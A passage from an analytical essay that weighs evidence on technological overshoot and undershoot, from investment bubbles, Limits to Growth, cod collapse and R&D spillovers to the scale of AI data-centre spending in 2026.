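The first is uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology, which lets investors make very different guesses about what a company is worth. The second is a story that brings those guesses into line, often after a dramatic public event, as happened in aviation after Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic. The third is the presence of what Goldfarb and Kirsch call "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology. Someone excited by electric cars would sooner buy shares in Tesla than in General Motors, which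 makes many other vehicles. The fourth is novice investors, who are more likely to join in when they can picture themselves using the product.

Such stories can affect what companies build as well as what their shares cost, as the hundred-day claim about internet traffic did.

According to the press release, the four causes helped to separate wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking in all 30 recent cases on which Goldfarb and Kirsch tested their theory. That is impressive, but it is not quite a forecast. The book came out in 2019, well after the fall in internet shares, and knowing the outcome could easily influence a judgement about how uncertain a technology had been or how compelling its story was. A stricter test would score new technologies and publish the scores before anyone knows the outcome.

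Some of the causes are also easier to observe in advance than others. An analyst can tell early on whether a technology's profits are uncertain and whether specialised companies ("pure plays") have shares for sale. Rising prices often attract press coverage and novice investors, so these may only show that a boom has already begun. Novices are also a problem because Goldfarb and Kirsch use their arrival both to identify bubbles and to partly explain them. The presence of pure plays does not have this problem and is probably the most useful of the four causes for prediction.

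### Perez's long cycle

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long-run technological change, makes a much broader claim in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides modern history into five revolutions: the early factories of the late 18th century; steam and railways from about 1830; steel and heavy engineering from the 1870s; mass production from the early 20th century; and information technology from the 1970s.

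Perez treats overbuilding as a normal part of how a major technology becomes established. In her account, each technological revolution begins with an installation period, when growth in older industries has slowed and their investors pour money into the new technology. They build too much, and a crash follows. During the deployment period that comes next, businesses and governments learn to use what the investors paid for, and the benefits spread, sometimes in a "golden age".

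In a 2025 column in The Irish Times, Perez treats AI as an extension of the information technology revolution and says "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." The column places AI in the installation period. But information technology already had a major crash in 2000, nearly 30 years after the start date Perez gives for the revolution. If installation can continue for another quarter of a century and end in a second crash, the theory puts almost no limit on when a crash should come and would be hard to disprove.

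The evidence for the cycle is also thin. Only four of the five revolutions are complete. If each had an even chance of a crash, all four would have one about 6% of the time, so four out of four would be reasonably good evidence if Perez had defined the revolutions and their turning points without knowing when markets crashed. Nobody can do that for the 19th century. The cycle also doesn't help much in predicting the next boom. An investor in 1955 would have had to guess whether it would be in nuclear power, plastics or computers.

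## Economic growth and natural limits

The busts described so far hit particular industries, and the wider economy eventually went on growing. An older and broader claim is that whole economies grow past what their surroundings can sustain. The best-known statement of this claim is *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows (1972) wrote with three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The general account of overshoot given earlier comes from the book's 2004 update.

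### Growth, a limit and a delay

Population and industry both feed their own growth. More people have more children, and more factories make it easier to build factories. But farmland, minerals and the capacity of air and water to absorb waste are finite. People often feel the effects of passing a limit only years later, so they may not stop when they reach it.

Meadows illustrates the delay with the insecticide DDT. Some of it evaporates after spraying, falls into the sea and passes from plankton to fish to people. In a simulation, the world starts to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stops in 2000. The amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995. If people wait for signs of harm before acting, the harm will therefore keep growing for some time after they act.

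The book's computer model, World3, applies this reasoning to the whole world from 1900 to 2100. Its "standard run" continues the patterns of 1900–1970. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) explains that the model assumes 5% of industrial capital goes into extracting resources until nearly half of the original stock is gone. That share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock is left. Less capital remains for farms, clinics and new factories, so industrial output and food supplies fall, and eventually population does too.

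In The Limits to Growth (1972), doubling the assumed supply of resources still leads to collapse, but pollution becomes the cause. Another scenario assumes practically unlimited resources, doubled crop yields and factories that pollute at a quarter of the 1970 rate. Growth eventually outruns these gains, and collapse comes late in the 21st century. The scenario that avoids collapse adds two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial output.

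The book did not predict collapse by 2000, although critics have often said it did. Turner points out that the economy is still growing in 2000 in all of the book's scenarios.

### How much delay is too much?

A much simpler model shows how long a delay has to be to cause overshoot. In 1948 the ecologist George Evelyn Hutchinson was trying to explain why the numbers of some animals, such as water fleas, rise and fall. The number of eggs a water flea lays depends on how much food there was when the eggs were forming, and by the time they hatch many other young may have arrived. Hutchinson wrote this as

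dx/dt = r × x(t) × [1 − x(t − T)/K],

where x is the population, r is its growth rate when food is plentiful, K is the number the environment can support and T is the delay. Growth today depends on how crowded the environment was T years ago.

The population's path depends on r multiplied by T, and *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) gives two thresholds for this product. If rT is below 1/e (about 0.37), the population approaches K smoothly. If rT is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the population overshoots K and then settles in ever smaller swings, while above π/2 it never settles.

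Suppose the environment can support 1,000 animals, the growth rate is 15% a year, and the population has stood at 100 for some time before it begins to grow. Solving the equation step by step gives these results:

| Delay | rT | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.30 | Rises smoothly to 1,000 |
| 8 years | 1.20 | Peaks at about 1,470, falls to about 720, then settles at 1,000 |
| 11 years | 1.65 | Peaks at about 2,120, falls to about 280, then keeps cycling |

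With the 8-year delay, the population passes 1,000 after about 18 years. It keeps growing for another 8 years because it is responding to conditions 8 years earlier, when there was still room to grow.

Growth stops smoothly if the warning takes less than about half the population's doubling time to arrive, and never settles if it takes more than about 2.3 doubling times. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so by this rough guide a delay of more than 12 years would cause some overshoot. Many effects of carbon dioxide take longer than that to appear. Delay was also a problem for power stations that took ten years to build.

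In Hutchinson's equation, the carrying capacity K never changes, so the population can always recover from overshoot. In World3, overshoot can lower the carrying capacity, as happens when a herd grazes a pasture so hard that the soil washes away. The resulting collapse is then lasting.

### Testing the scenarios

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970–2000 on eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, industrial output, services, pollution and remaining resources. The standard run fitted much better than the alternatives, with average errors below 20% on everything except the death rate. Its population figure was close partly because errors in births and deaths cancelled out. Turner (2014) updated the comparison, and the standard run again fitted best.

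This is a respectable record for a model from 1972, but it hardly tests the prediction of collapse. By Turner's estimates, between 76% and 91% of the original fossil fuels were still in the ground in 2000, so the steep rise in extraction costs had not begun. Pollution was also too low to have much effect in the model, where it cuts life expectancy by 10% only at 40 times its 1970 level. The world grew roughly as the model projected, but anyone expecting growth to continue would have predicted the same. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) add that the model's assumptions about resources and pollution, which cause its collapses, are hard to test with the available data.

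Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared scenarios from a later version of World3 with data available in 2019. It added human welfare and the ecological footprint to the comparison, for a total of ten variables. A scenario scored a point for each variable it fitted best, if both its level and its rate of change were reasonably close to the data. Tied scenarios each scored a point. For two of the variables, no scenario fitted the data well enough to score.

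| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past patterns continue | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Also new social priorities | Population and welfare stabilize | 3 |

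These scores are weak evidence about which future is coming, because the scenarios barely diverge before 2020. For population, three of them were 5–6% too low and the fourth was 11% too low. Herrington acknowledges in an earlier thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020, under the surname Branderhorst), that a few more years of data could reverse the result. The test was also weak, since the scenario that scored best assumes that pollution emissions would fall by 10% between 2000 and 2020, whereas carbon dioxide emissions rose.

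Growth does not continue through the century in any of the four scenarios, so the comparison could not have favoured continued growth. Such comparisons do not examine the value judgements built into the choice of scenarios, but *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) does.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust the model's settings to fit the data. The best version had 18% less overall error than business as usual, and its simulated society collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short. But the computer could vary 35 settings to fit eight sets of data, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, and the error for human welfare doubled. One of the new settings is impossible because it gives the world 102 workers for every 100 people of working age. Another lengthens the delay before pollution does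 harm from 20 years to 116, which postpones the pollution peak by about half a century.

Nebel and colleagues also see signs of a turn to decline in the United Nations' human development index, which began to fall in 2019. Covid is a simpler explanation, and the index has since recovered. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) uses motor vehicle production as a proxy for the whole economy and forecasts that world population will start falling around 2030. Vehicle production is a weak proxy because people can buy fewer cars while spending more on other things. United Nations demographers expect population to peak in the 2080s. The forecasts by Nebel and colleagues and by Warm are specific enough that they could be proved wrong within a few years.

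### How many Earths?

Mathis Wackernagel and William Rees developed the ecological footprint in the 1990s to measure overshoot directly. It adds up the cropland, pasture, forest, fishing grounds and built-up land that people use, plus the forest needed to absorb their carbon dioxide, and compares the total with what the planet has. Earth Overshoot Day, which is calculated from the same accounts, fell on the 211th day of 2026, which means humanity was using 365/211, or about 1.73, Earths.

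Linus Blomqvist and colleagues objected in *Does the Shoe Fit?* (2013) that practically all of the overshoot comes from carbon. Carbon makes up about 60% of the footprint, or roughly 1.04 of the 1.73 Earths, leaving 0.69 for everything else. The carbon figure depends heavily on how much carbon a hectare of forest absorbs. If it absorbed twice as much, the total would fall to about 1.21 Earths, and at four times as much there would be no overshoot, even though the same emissions would be warming the planet.

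The accounts also cannot show that farmers are using too much cropland. They compare the land farmers use with the land available at its current yields, so the two roughly match even where farming is wearing out the soil. Rees and Wackernagel replied that this makes the footprint an underestimate and that the carbon overshoot is real. They are right that carbon dioxide is building up, but its concentration in the air measures this better than a number of Earths does. The footprint is useful as a rough warning, but it cannot be used to predict whether or when a collapse will come.

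### The cod that did not come back

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is an example of overshoot with measurable results. Large foreign trawlers arrived in the 1950s and 1960s, and the catch of northern cod reached about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling sharply. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and excluded most foreign boats, but then expanded its own fleet.

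*Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited* (Liz, 2014) gives a simple model of fishing that explains why more boats can catch fewer fish. If boats take a share h of the stock each year, and the stock grows at rate r when it is small, the stock settles at 1 − h/r of its unfished size. If r is 40%, taking 20% a year leaves half the unfished stock and yields an annual catch equal to 10% of it. Taking 30% leaves only a quarter, and the catch drops to 7.5%. At 40%, the fish die out. Each boat owner still gains from fishing harder because the other owners bear most of the loss.

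Canadian scientists were slow to see the decline in cod because they estimated the stock partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. Cod gather in dense shoals, which crews could find with sonar, so catches per hour stayed high while the stock shrank. After correcting the estimates, the scientists advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The government set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. By the time the government closed the fishery in July 1992, the spawning stock had fallen by about 99% since the early 1960s. The closure put around 30,000 people out of work.

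Many expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted 32. Cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, probably contributed to the collapse and slowed the recovery. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch. The reopening reflects both a recovery and an earlier decision by scientists to lower the level at which they consider the stock critical.

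### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, used to be the standard example of a society that destroyed itself by overshoot. In the version that Jared Diamond popularized in *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their palm forest, ran short of food and fought one another. Their population fell from perhaps 15,000 or more to about 3,000 by the time the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested whether Easter Island's population crashed in the 1600s in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024). They sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains were in a Paris museum. After a population crash, later generations descend from fewer people, so their DNA is less varied. The islanders' DNA showed a small founding population that grew until the 1860s, with no sign of a crash in the 1600s. The test could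 have missed a brief or modest fall, but probably not the loss of four-fifths of the population.

Easter Island's forest disappeared, though rats that ate the palm nuts may have helped to destroy it. The islanders used trees faster than they grew back, but the population apparently did not outgrow what the island could support. They covered gardens with stones to keep the soil moist and went on farming. The documented population crash came after 1862, when slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people and smallpox followed. By 1877 only about 110 islanders were left.

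### Prices and the bet

Economists objected to *The Limits to Growth* from the start because its model, World3, has no prices. Herrington summarizes Robert Solow's 1973 argument that a scarce resource becomes more expensive, which encourages people to use less of it and find alternatives. Telephone companies, for example, replaced much of their copper wire with glass fibre. On this view, invention keeps moving the limit, so we cannot use a fixed stock of resources to predict when growth must stop.

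In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and "bought" $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the $1,000 basket had become 58% cheaper.

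The timing of the bet favored Simon, because metal prices were high in 1980 and a recession soon cut demand. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods since 1900. But that does not prove Ehrlich's larger point either, since prices can rise for ten years because mines take time to open, even if the world is not running out of anything.

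The bet was also about resources for which prices work unusually well. The owner of a copper mine can gain by saving ore for later. Nobody owned the cod in the sea, and when fish become scarce, the higher price gives boats a reason to chase the last ones. People who release carbon dioxide often pay nothing for the damage. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil-fuel subsidies, including damage that nobody is charged for, come to 6.4% of world GDP. Solow expected governments to respond to pollution with taxes and regulation, but they have only partly done so.

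### When to expect overshoot

Overshoot is most likely when the warning comes late, anyone can use the resource without paying for the harm, and the resource recovers slowly or not at all. Metals have long lead times, but they have owners, and people can recycle them. The cod came close to meeting all three conditions. Canada could limit access after 1977, but pressure to keep boats and fish plants working had an effect similar to open access. Carbon dioxide meets the conditions more fully, since much of it stays in the air for centuries.

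Even then, people can act before the damage is complete. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The gases last for decades, and every country could release them. In 1987 governments agreed to cut them, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Governments had an early warning based on good science, and manufacturers could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost.

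An investment boom usually meets only the first condition. Idle data centres lose money for their owners and lenders, which gives them a strong reason to stop expanding, and building too many does not destroy future demand for computing. Fisheries and pollution are therefore a poor guide to whether AI investment will end in a bust. They are more relevant to the prediction about AI use, because some harms from AI, like those from leaded petrol, may fall on people who did not choose it and appear only after its use is widespread.

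## Technologies that were built too little or held back

Most of the research described so far looked for excess. People can also undershoot, building or using less of a technology than would have been worthwhile. This is harder to notice because a medicine that nobody developed leaves no trace, unlike a bankrupt railway, which leaves creditors and miles of track.

### Why companies do too little research

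Inventors rarely receive all the benefit of their inventions. Customers usually gain more than they pay, rivals copy the idea, and later inventors build on it. Morck cites Alexander Graham Bell, who made a decent return on the telephone while others made far more by finding uses for it. A company setting its research budget considers only its own share of the benefit, so it may turn down a project whose benefit to society would far exceed its cost. Companies may similarly refuse to be the first to build in an untested market.

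Business stealing and duplicated work can push research too high instead, so economists have to measure whether there is too little overall.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the gains that a company's research brings to other companies from the losses it causes rivals. Two companies can be close in technology, because they patent in the same fields, or close in the market, because they sell the same products, and many pairs are close in only one of these ways. If research spreads useful knowledge, a company should become more productive when companies close to it in technology spend more on research. If research takes customers from rivals, a company's shares should lose value when its competitors spend more. Bloom and colleagues found both effects, but the first was much larger. Because companies in a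 promising field might all raise their spending at once, which could look like a spillover, they also used changes in tax breaks, which alter research budgets for reasons that have little to do with how promising a field is.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with nearly three times as many companies and data up to 2015. They put the yearly return on extra research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the company that pays for it, compared with 55% and 20.7% in the original study. By their formula, about 10 of the company's 13.6 points are sales taken from rivals, so business stealing is a large part of why companies do research. But the knowledge that spills over to other companies is worth about 54 points. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation treats all companies as alike and the measured links as causal, but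 the gap between the return to society and the return to the company is wide.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, start from the whole economy instead. Imagine that everyone stopped doing research for a year and then carried on exactly where they had left off. The country would save a year's research spending, but it would reach every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit of each dollar of research is then

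(g / r) / (x / y),

where g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate and x/y is the share of GDP spent on research. For the United States, that gives (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027, or about $13 for every dollar. Failed and duplicated projects are already included, because their costs are part of total spending.

This method credits research with all growth, which is its main weakness. If new ideas are useful only once companies have bought the equipment that embodies them, the cost of that equipment has to be counted too, and the return falls to about $4. If half of all growth also came from learning on the job rather than from research, the return would fall to $2. On the other hand, the baseline leaves out most of the value of longer lives.

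These figures are averages, and the return on the next dollar could be lower. In the most pessimistic case that Jones and Summers consider, doubling research would produce only 17% more innovation, and the next dollar would return 28% of the average. If the average is $4, the next dollar would return about $1.10 and would barely be worth spending. But that result requires the most pessimistic version of both corrections.

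Jones and Williams (1998) conclude in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. Their 1997 draft starts from a social return of 30%, which is low for this literature, and arrives at a multiple of at least four. The reasoning is roughly that the return falls as research takes up a larger share of GDP. If the return halves each time that share doubles, spending would have to quadruple before the return fell from 30% to 7.5%, which is closer to what ordinary investments earn.

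### Can a mania make up the shortfall?

Governments try to close this gap with patents and subsidies, but Morck doubts that either works well. Patent owners can block later inventors, and officials are poor at predicting which technologies will succeed. Morck argues that stock-market manias have worked better. During a mania, people invest in new technology that more cautious investors would not have funded. Many of them lose money, but the technology remains and other people benefit from it.

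On this view, a boom can be bigger than is good for its investors but still smaller than would be best for society. Suppose investors in a boom spend $100 billion on research, which earns them $70 billion and is worth another $200 billion to everyone else. The investors lose $30 billion, but society as a whole gains $170 billion and might have gained more from a bigger boom.

Morck cites a model by the economist Kevin Lansing in which technology bubbles are worth the crashes they cause if the social return is more than 2.5 times the private return. The ratio is 4.2 with the figures that Lucking and colleagues report, but 2.7, just above the threshold, with the original figures.

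The internet boom offers a better test, because research funded with easy money might have been poor. Lucking and colleagues found that the social return to research dipped somewhat in the late 1990s and then recovered, and by 2015 it was about 60%, close to its 1985 level. Research done during the boom was apparently almost as useful as any other, which supports Morck's view. But the return is an average over all research in the period, and the extra projects funded during the boom may have been worse. Morck says booms especially help young companies with no record of earnings. Such companies are usually small, and Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller companies benefits others less, because these companies work in narrower fields.

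A more serious problem is that booms fund a lot besides research. Building a third railway to Harrogate, for example, probably did nothing to improve railway technology. Morck reports that research grows faster than other investment during bubbles, but many of the manias Morck describes, including the canals and railways, mostly funded construction. Construction can also benefit the public, as the British railways probably did, but high returns to research are not evidence that it was worth laying a second fibre-optic cable beside an empty one.

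Morck's historical evidence also lacks a good comparison. The power grids survived the crash of 1929 and the internet survived the crash of 2000, but people would have built some of both without a mania. The economic historian Alexander Field, whom Morck cites, considers the 1930s, which began with a crash, the most technologically progressive decade of the 20th century. The boom of the 1920s may have paid for the groundwork, or inventors may not need manias. Morck also argues that countries with stock markets prone to manias outcompeted the others. Speculators helped to cover Britain with railways and telegraph lines, while France, which had curbed speculation since a crash in 1720, had only 750 miles of telegraph wire by 1852. But Britain and France differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the claim.

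The argument is weakest for booms that end in a banking crisis. Suppose a boom raises American research spending by a fifth for five years. The extra spending totals 2.7% of one year's GDP. If each dollar yields $5 of benefit, which Jones and Summers consider conservative, the gain is 13.5% of a year's GDP. Morck cites estimates that financial crises lower long-run GDP by 2–10%. Even a permanent loss of 2%, discounted at 5% a year, adds up to 40% of a year's GDP, about three times the gain. Morck largely accepts the point and wants governments to restrain credit during manias rather than prevent the manias themselves. The boom of the 1990s, which did not cause a banking crisis, may well have done more good than harm. But Morck concedes that economists' attempts to compare the gains with the losses are "remarkably rare".

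### Technologies that people left alone

Societies can undershoot by doing too little research or by choosing not to use a technology that already works. The research group AI Impacts collects cases of the second kind in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, partly to judge how worries about AI might affect its development. The project looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen mainly on others.

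Nuclear power is the largest of these cases. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, but American utilities have completed almost none that they began after 1978. Italy had closed all its plants by 1990, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power mainly because of public opinion, expressed in referendums and elections after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. In the United States, opponents blocked individual plants but never won a national ban, and cost was the main obstacle. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. It attributes much of this increase to stricter safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction. Utilities cancelled plants partly because of regulation,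 but also because they had ordered more power stations than they needed.

Whether the United States should have built more reactors depends on what they would have replaced. AI Impacts estimates that if reactors were cheaper to build, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money. In the 1980s the alternative was mostly coal, so the country probably built too few reactors, if it could have kept their cost down. South Korea kept costs down, but they rose in most other countries.

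The German decision is easier to judge, because the plants already existed. A study cited by AI Impacts found that closing about half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and that air pollution from the replacement power caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion. On these figures, closing the plants was a mistake.

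Supersonic airliners are often mentioned alongside nuclear power as a technology that was held back. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of a book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, blames alarmist politics and press coverage for the fate of both, while granting that both had practical drawbacks. For airliners, those drawbacks were probably enough to explain the failure. Supersonic aircraft have to be thin to limit drag, so Concorde had room for only about 100 passengers. It burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, a few months before the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. They expected the ban, and it contributed to their decision. Still, Britain and France never recovered what they spent on developing Concorde, which makes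 it a better example of overshoot than of a technology held back. The ban may have been too crude, because it limited speed rather than noise and so gave engineers little reason to design a quieter aircraft.

AI Impacts also lists genetically modified crops as a technology that some countries resisted. In Europe, public opinion turned against them before the law did. The crops arrived just after the scandal over mad cow disease, and supermarkets dropped them. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 member countries have been free to ban farmers from growing even approved crops. European farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Yet Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its livestock, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such crops are dangerous.

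Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) pooled 147 studies from around the world and found that genetically modified crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe probably gave up less than the average. Its restraint looks like a mistake, though one that didn't do Europeans much harm. It may have done more harm in Africa, where some governments feared losing European customers if they let farmers plant the crops.

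Restraint was almost certainly right for human reproductive cloning. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Trying the same with people would have risked many miscarriages and sick children. Britain and many other countries banned it. The United States has no federal ban, but the danger and the disapproval of other scientists seem to have been enough to deter people there. Few people had much to gain from cloning anyway, because fertility clinics could already help many of the couples who might have paid for it.

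Professional norms have also held back more useful technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* includes the case of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first Covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Regulators and ethics committees have a reason to be too cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

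AI Impacts' biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Earlier vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the public, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. Utilities likewise do not profit from the cleaner air that nuclear power brings. To that extent, these cases have the same cause as the shortfall in research: people did not pursue the benefit because they could not collect it.

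### Solar panels and electric motors

Projections of a technology's growth can be much too low as well as much too high. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency made much the same error year after year, updating the starting point but assuming that yearly installations would stay roughly level. It describes these projections as what would follow from existing policies, not as forecasts.

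The projections missed a feedback between price and use. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number produced has doubled, and each fall brought in more buyers. Growth from 23 to 2,000 gigawatts is more than six doublings, enough to cut the price by about three-quarters. AI Impacts thinks nuclear power was on a similar path until about 1970, when opposition and regulation meant that fewer plants were built and there was less chance to learn how to build them cheaply. If so, holding back a technology can make it look less worthwhile than it would have become.

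Official projections had far underestimated the use of solar power, but manufacturers still overbuilt. By 2024 the world's factories could make about twice as many solar panels as people were installing, and many Chinese manufacturers were losing money.

Even a technology that is plainly better can take decades to spread. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and did not supply half of it until about 1920.

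Factories had to be reorganized to gain much from electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts running through the whole building. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this worked best in a new, single-storey building. David links about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

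It is less clear that factory owners were too slow to adopt electricity. Suppose a new factory costs $100,000, whether it runs on steam or electricity, and the electric one saves $5,000 a year. An owner who needs a new factory should choose electricity. But an owner whose steam-powered factory is still sound would be spending $100,000 to save $5,000 a year, so he could sensibly wait for the old building to wear out. Society may still have lost from the delay, because the first owners to convert showed others how to lay out an electric factory and got nothing for doing so.

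Electricity is another case in which investors were too eager while users were too slow. London's bubble in electric-lighting shares burst in 1882, when hardly any factory had an electric motor.

### Counting both kinds of error

The three large counts of technology booms were based on prices that rose and then fell, and none included an equally careful test for technologies that got too little money. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied transport forecasts and counted errors in both directions, which is rare. Their results differed for roads and railways.

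Overbuilding is easier to notice than underbuilding because it leads to bankruptcies, so historians can overestimate how often societies overshoot. In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies, investors overbuild 40, underbuild 40 and get 20 about right. If historians notice nine in ten of the overbuilt ones but only three in ten of the underbuilt ones, they will find 36 cases of overshoot and 12 of undershoot. They will conclude that overshoot is three times as common as undershoot, although the two are equally common.

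A fair count would start from a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. It would take the forecasts or building plans made for each at a fixed stage and apply the same margin, such as 20%, to misses in either direction. This would be hard but possible, at least for technologies whose planners left written forecasts. The count would still cover only errors that show up in customer demand. To learn whether society had too much or too little of a technology, researchers would also have to estimate the benefits and harms to everyone else, as economists have done for research.

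Without such a count, "systematically" is too strong a word for overshoot in technology in general. Forecasts of rail traffic do systematically overshoot, and large construction booms may too once they are under way. For research, most of the evidence suggests that societies systematically do too little.

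## How the AI build-out compares with past booms

AI companies spend heavily on research, but they are also building data centres on a scale that can be compared with the building of canals and railways. By most estimates, the build-out already costs more each year, as a share of the economy, than the fibre boom did. Unlike the fibre companies of 2001, AI companies in late 2026 had more customers than they could serve.

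### What the companies are spending

Five American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers because of the size of the data centres they run. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected figures for their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In billions of dollars:

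| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Most of the 2026 forecasts come from the companies. By June 2026, none of the five had published a formal plan for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year from contracts, leases and capacity targets. For example, the leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

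By September, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in the Brookings Institution paper *Financing the AI Buildout*, expected the five to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Alphabet's spending had already passed that point in the third quarter, when it reached $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company also sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. Its plan for the year would require another $63–73 billion of spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet has spending commitments of $1.08 trillion, some of which run past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. That is about two years of its revenue.

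### Why estimates of its size differ

Estimates of AI investment in 2026 range from 0.8% to 2.4% of American GDP, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, put it at about 0.8% in early 2026, and all investment in computing infrastructure at about 1.5%. Its AI figure includes computer spending above what the 2015–2022 trend would predict, plus data-centre construction and networking equipment. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) also gives 0.8%, for American data centres and factories that make IT equipment.

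The higher estimates start from company accounts. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, expect the biggest American technology companies to spend $670 billion in 2026, about 2% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $755 billion comes to 2.4%. But these totals include spending abroad and spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Two rough corrections close much of the gap. The first is to count only spending in the United States, which Epoch AI assumes is about 70% of the total. That leaves $529 billion of the $755 billion. The second is to subtract spending unrelated to the AI boom. If that equals the US share of the companies' 2022 spending, about $420 billion remains, or 1.3% of GDP. Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Epoch AI's figure is for the start of a year in which spending was rising fast.

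Company accounts can also understate the build-out, because hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that other companies pay to build (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). The paper also notes that the United States imports much of the equipment, so the boom adds less to GDP growth than its size suggests. But imports don't affect whether companies are building too much.

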